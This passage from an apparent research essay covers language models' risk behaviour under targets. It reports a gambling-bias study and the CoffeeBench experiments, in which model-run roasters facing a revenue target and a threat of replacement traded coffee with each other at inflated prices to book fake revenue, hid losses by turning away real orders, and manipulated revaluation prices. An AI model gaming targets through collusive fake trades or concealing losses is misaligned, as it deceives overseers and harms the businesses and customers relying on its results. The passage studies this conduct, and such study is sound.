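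A better test of imitation is whether models reproduce a human pattern that isn't obvious. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested for the realization effect. They gave several models stories about gains and losses, asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, and collected more than 53,000 usable answers. The models bet more after large paper losses, as Imas's participants did. But they also bet more after larger realized losses, when people would be expected to bet less.

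Walsh and Barkett then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, another small open model. They found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished paper outcomes from realized ones, even in new stories. Strengthening or weakening that pattern left the typical bet unchanged. The distinction apparently didn't affect how much the model bet, at least not through that pattern.

These results are only weak evidence against close imitation of the human effect, because Merkle and colleagues found a much smaller effect in people than Imas did. A model could also have learned a cruder habit from human writing, such as betting more after any large loss. A mixture of confusion and loosely human habits seems a more likely explanation for the behavior of the small models in these studies than a deliberate attempt to maximize the chance of reaching a target.

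### Stronger models under a sales target

More capable models may be better at pursuing a target. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, simulates a small coffee market in which language models run the farms, roasters and shops. In one experiment, the two competing roasters each had to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. The prompt said a roaster would keep its role if it hit the target and be replaced if it missed. No model had reached that revenue in 30 days without a target.

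GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time, ran one roaster, and one of four models ran the other. Instead of gambling, Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other the same amount of coffee at an inflated price, so that both could record the sales as revenue. When Astra ran both roasters, each sold the other 30 kilograms at 1,000 dollars per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded 30,000 dollars in revenue.

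A second experiment replaced the revenue target with a net income target of 8,000 dollars. The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which the roasters made such a trade.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
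| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target and refused, saying that the revenue would have no economic substance.

A probability maximizer that is short of its target does better with a trick that almost always works than with a gamble. The banks that relabelled their bonds in 2021 and 2022 also improved their recorded results without improving their finances. But the roasters had a trick available, so the experiment doesn't show whether Astra would have gambled without one.

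The messages also contain a small example of a system making sure it meets its target. One Astra first suggested a price of 800 dollars, which would have given each roaster 24,000 dollars, already above the target. The other raised it to 1,000 dollars to leave a margin in case of a delivery shortage. They gave up almost nothing to get the larger margin, as with a free check.

In the income experiment, the trick did lead to lost sales. The roasters sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for 12,000 dollars, about 1,700 times what it had cost, and each recorded the profit while keeping the overpriced coffee in stock. One then turned away real orders from both shops, because roasting would have used up the expensive coffee first and exposed the loss.

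Revaluing stock at market prices at the end made these trades rare. The two Astra roasters then tried to influence the market price used for the revaluation by holding back their best coffee from the shops and selling it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

In the benchmark's main experiment, where the models had to earn as much as they could over 90 days, none of the tested models traded with its rival or messaged it. Conduct was therefore worse with the target than with the open-ended goal, much as goal prompts led to more gambling than reward maximization in the investment game. But the CoffeeBench target was also very hard to reach honestly, and it came with a threat of replacement and a statement that nothing else would count. Any of these could have caused the difference.

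It is also unclear how far Astra was following orders. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes prompts that order a model to produce a result from prompts that only attach high stakes to the result. A model that cheats under the first kind of prompt may just be obeying, but under the second it has chosen to cheat. The CoffeeBench prompt falls between the two because it required the revenue but left the method to the model.

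Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, ended the trades at inflated prices. The models then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling coffee at a loss.
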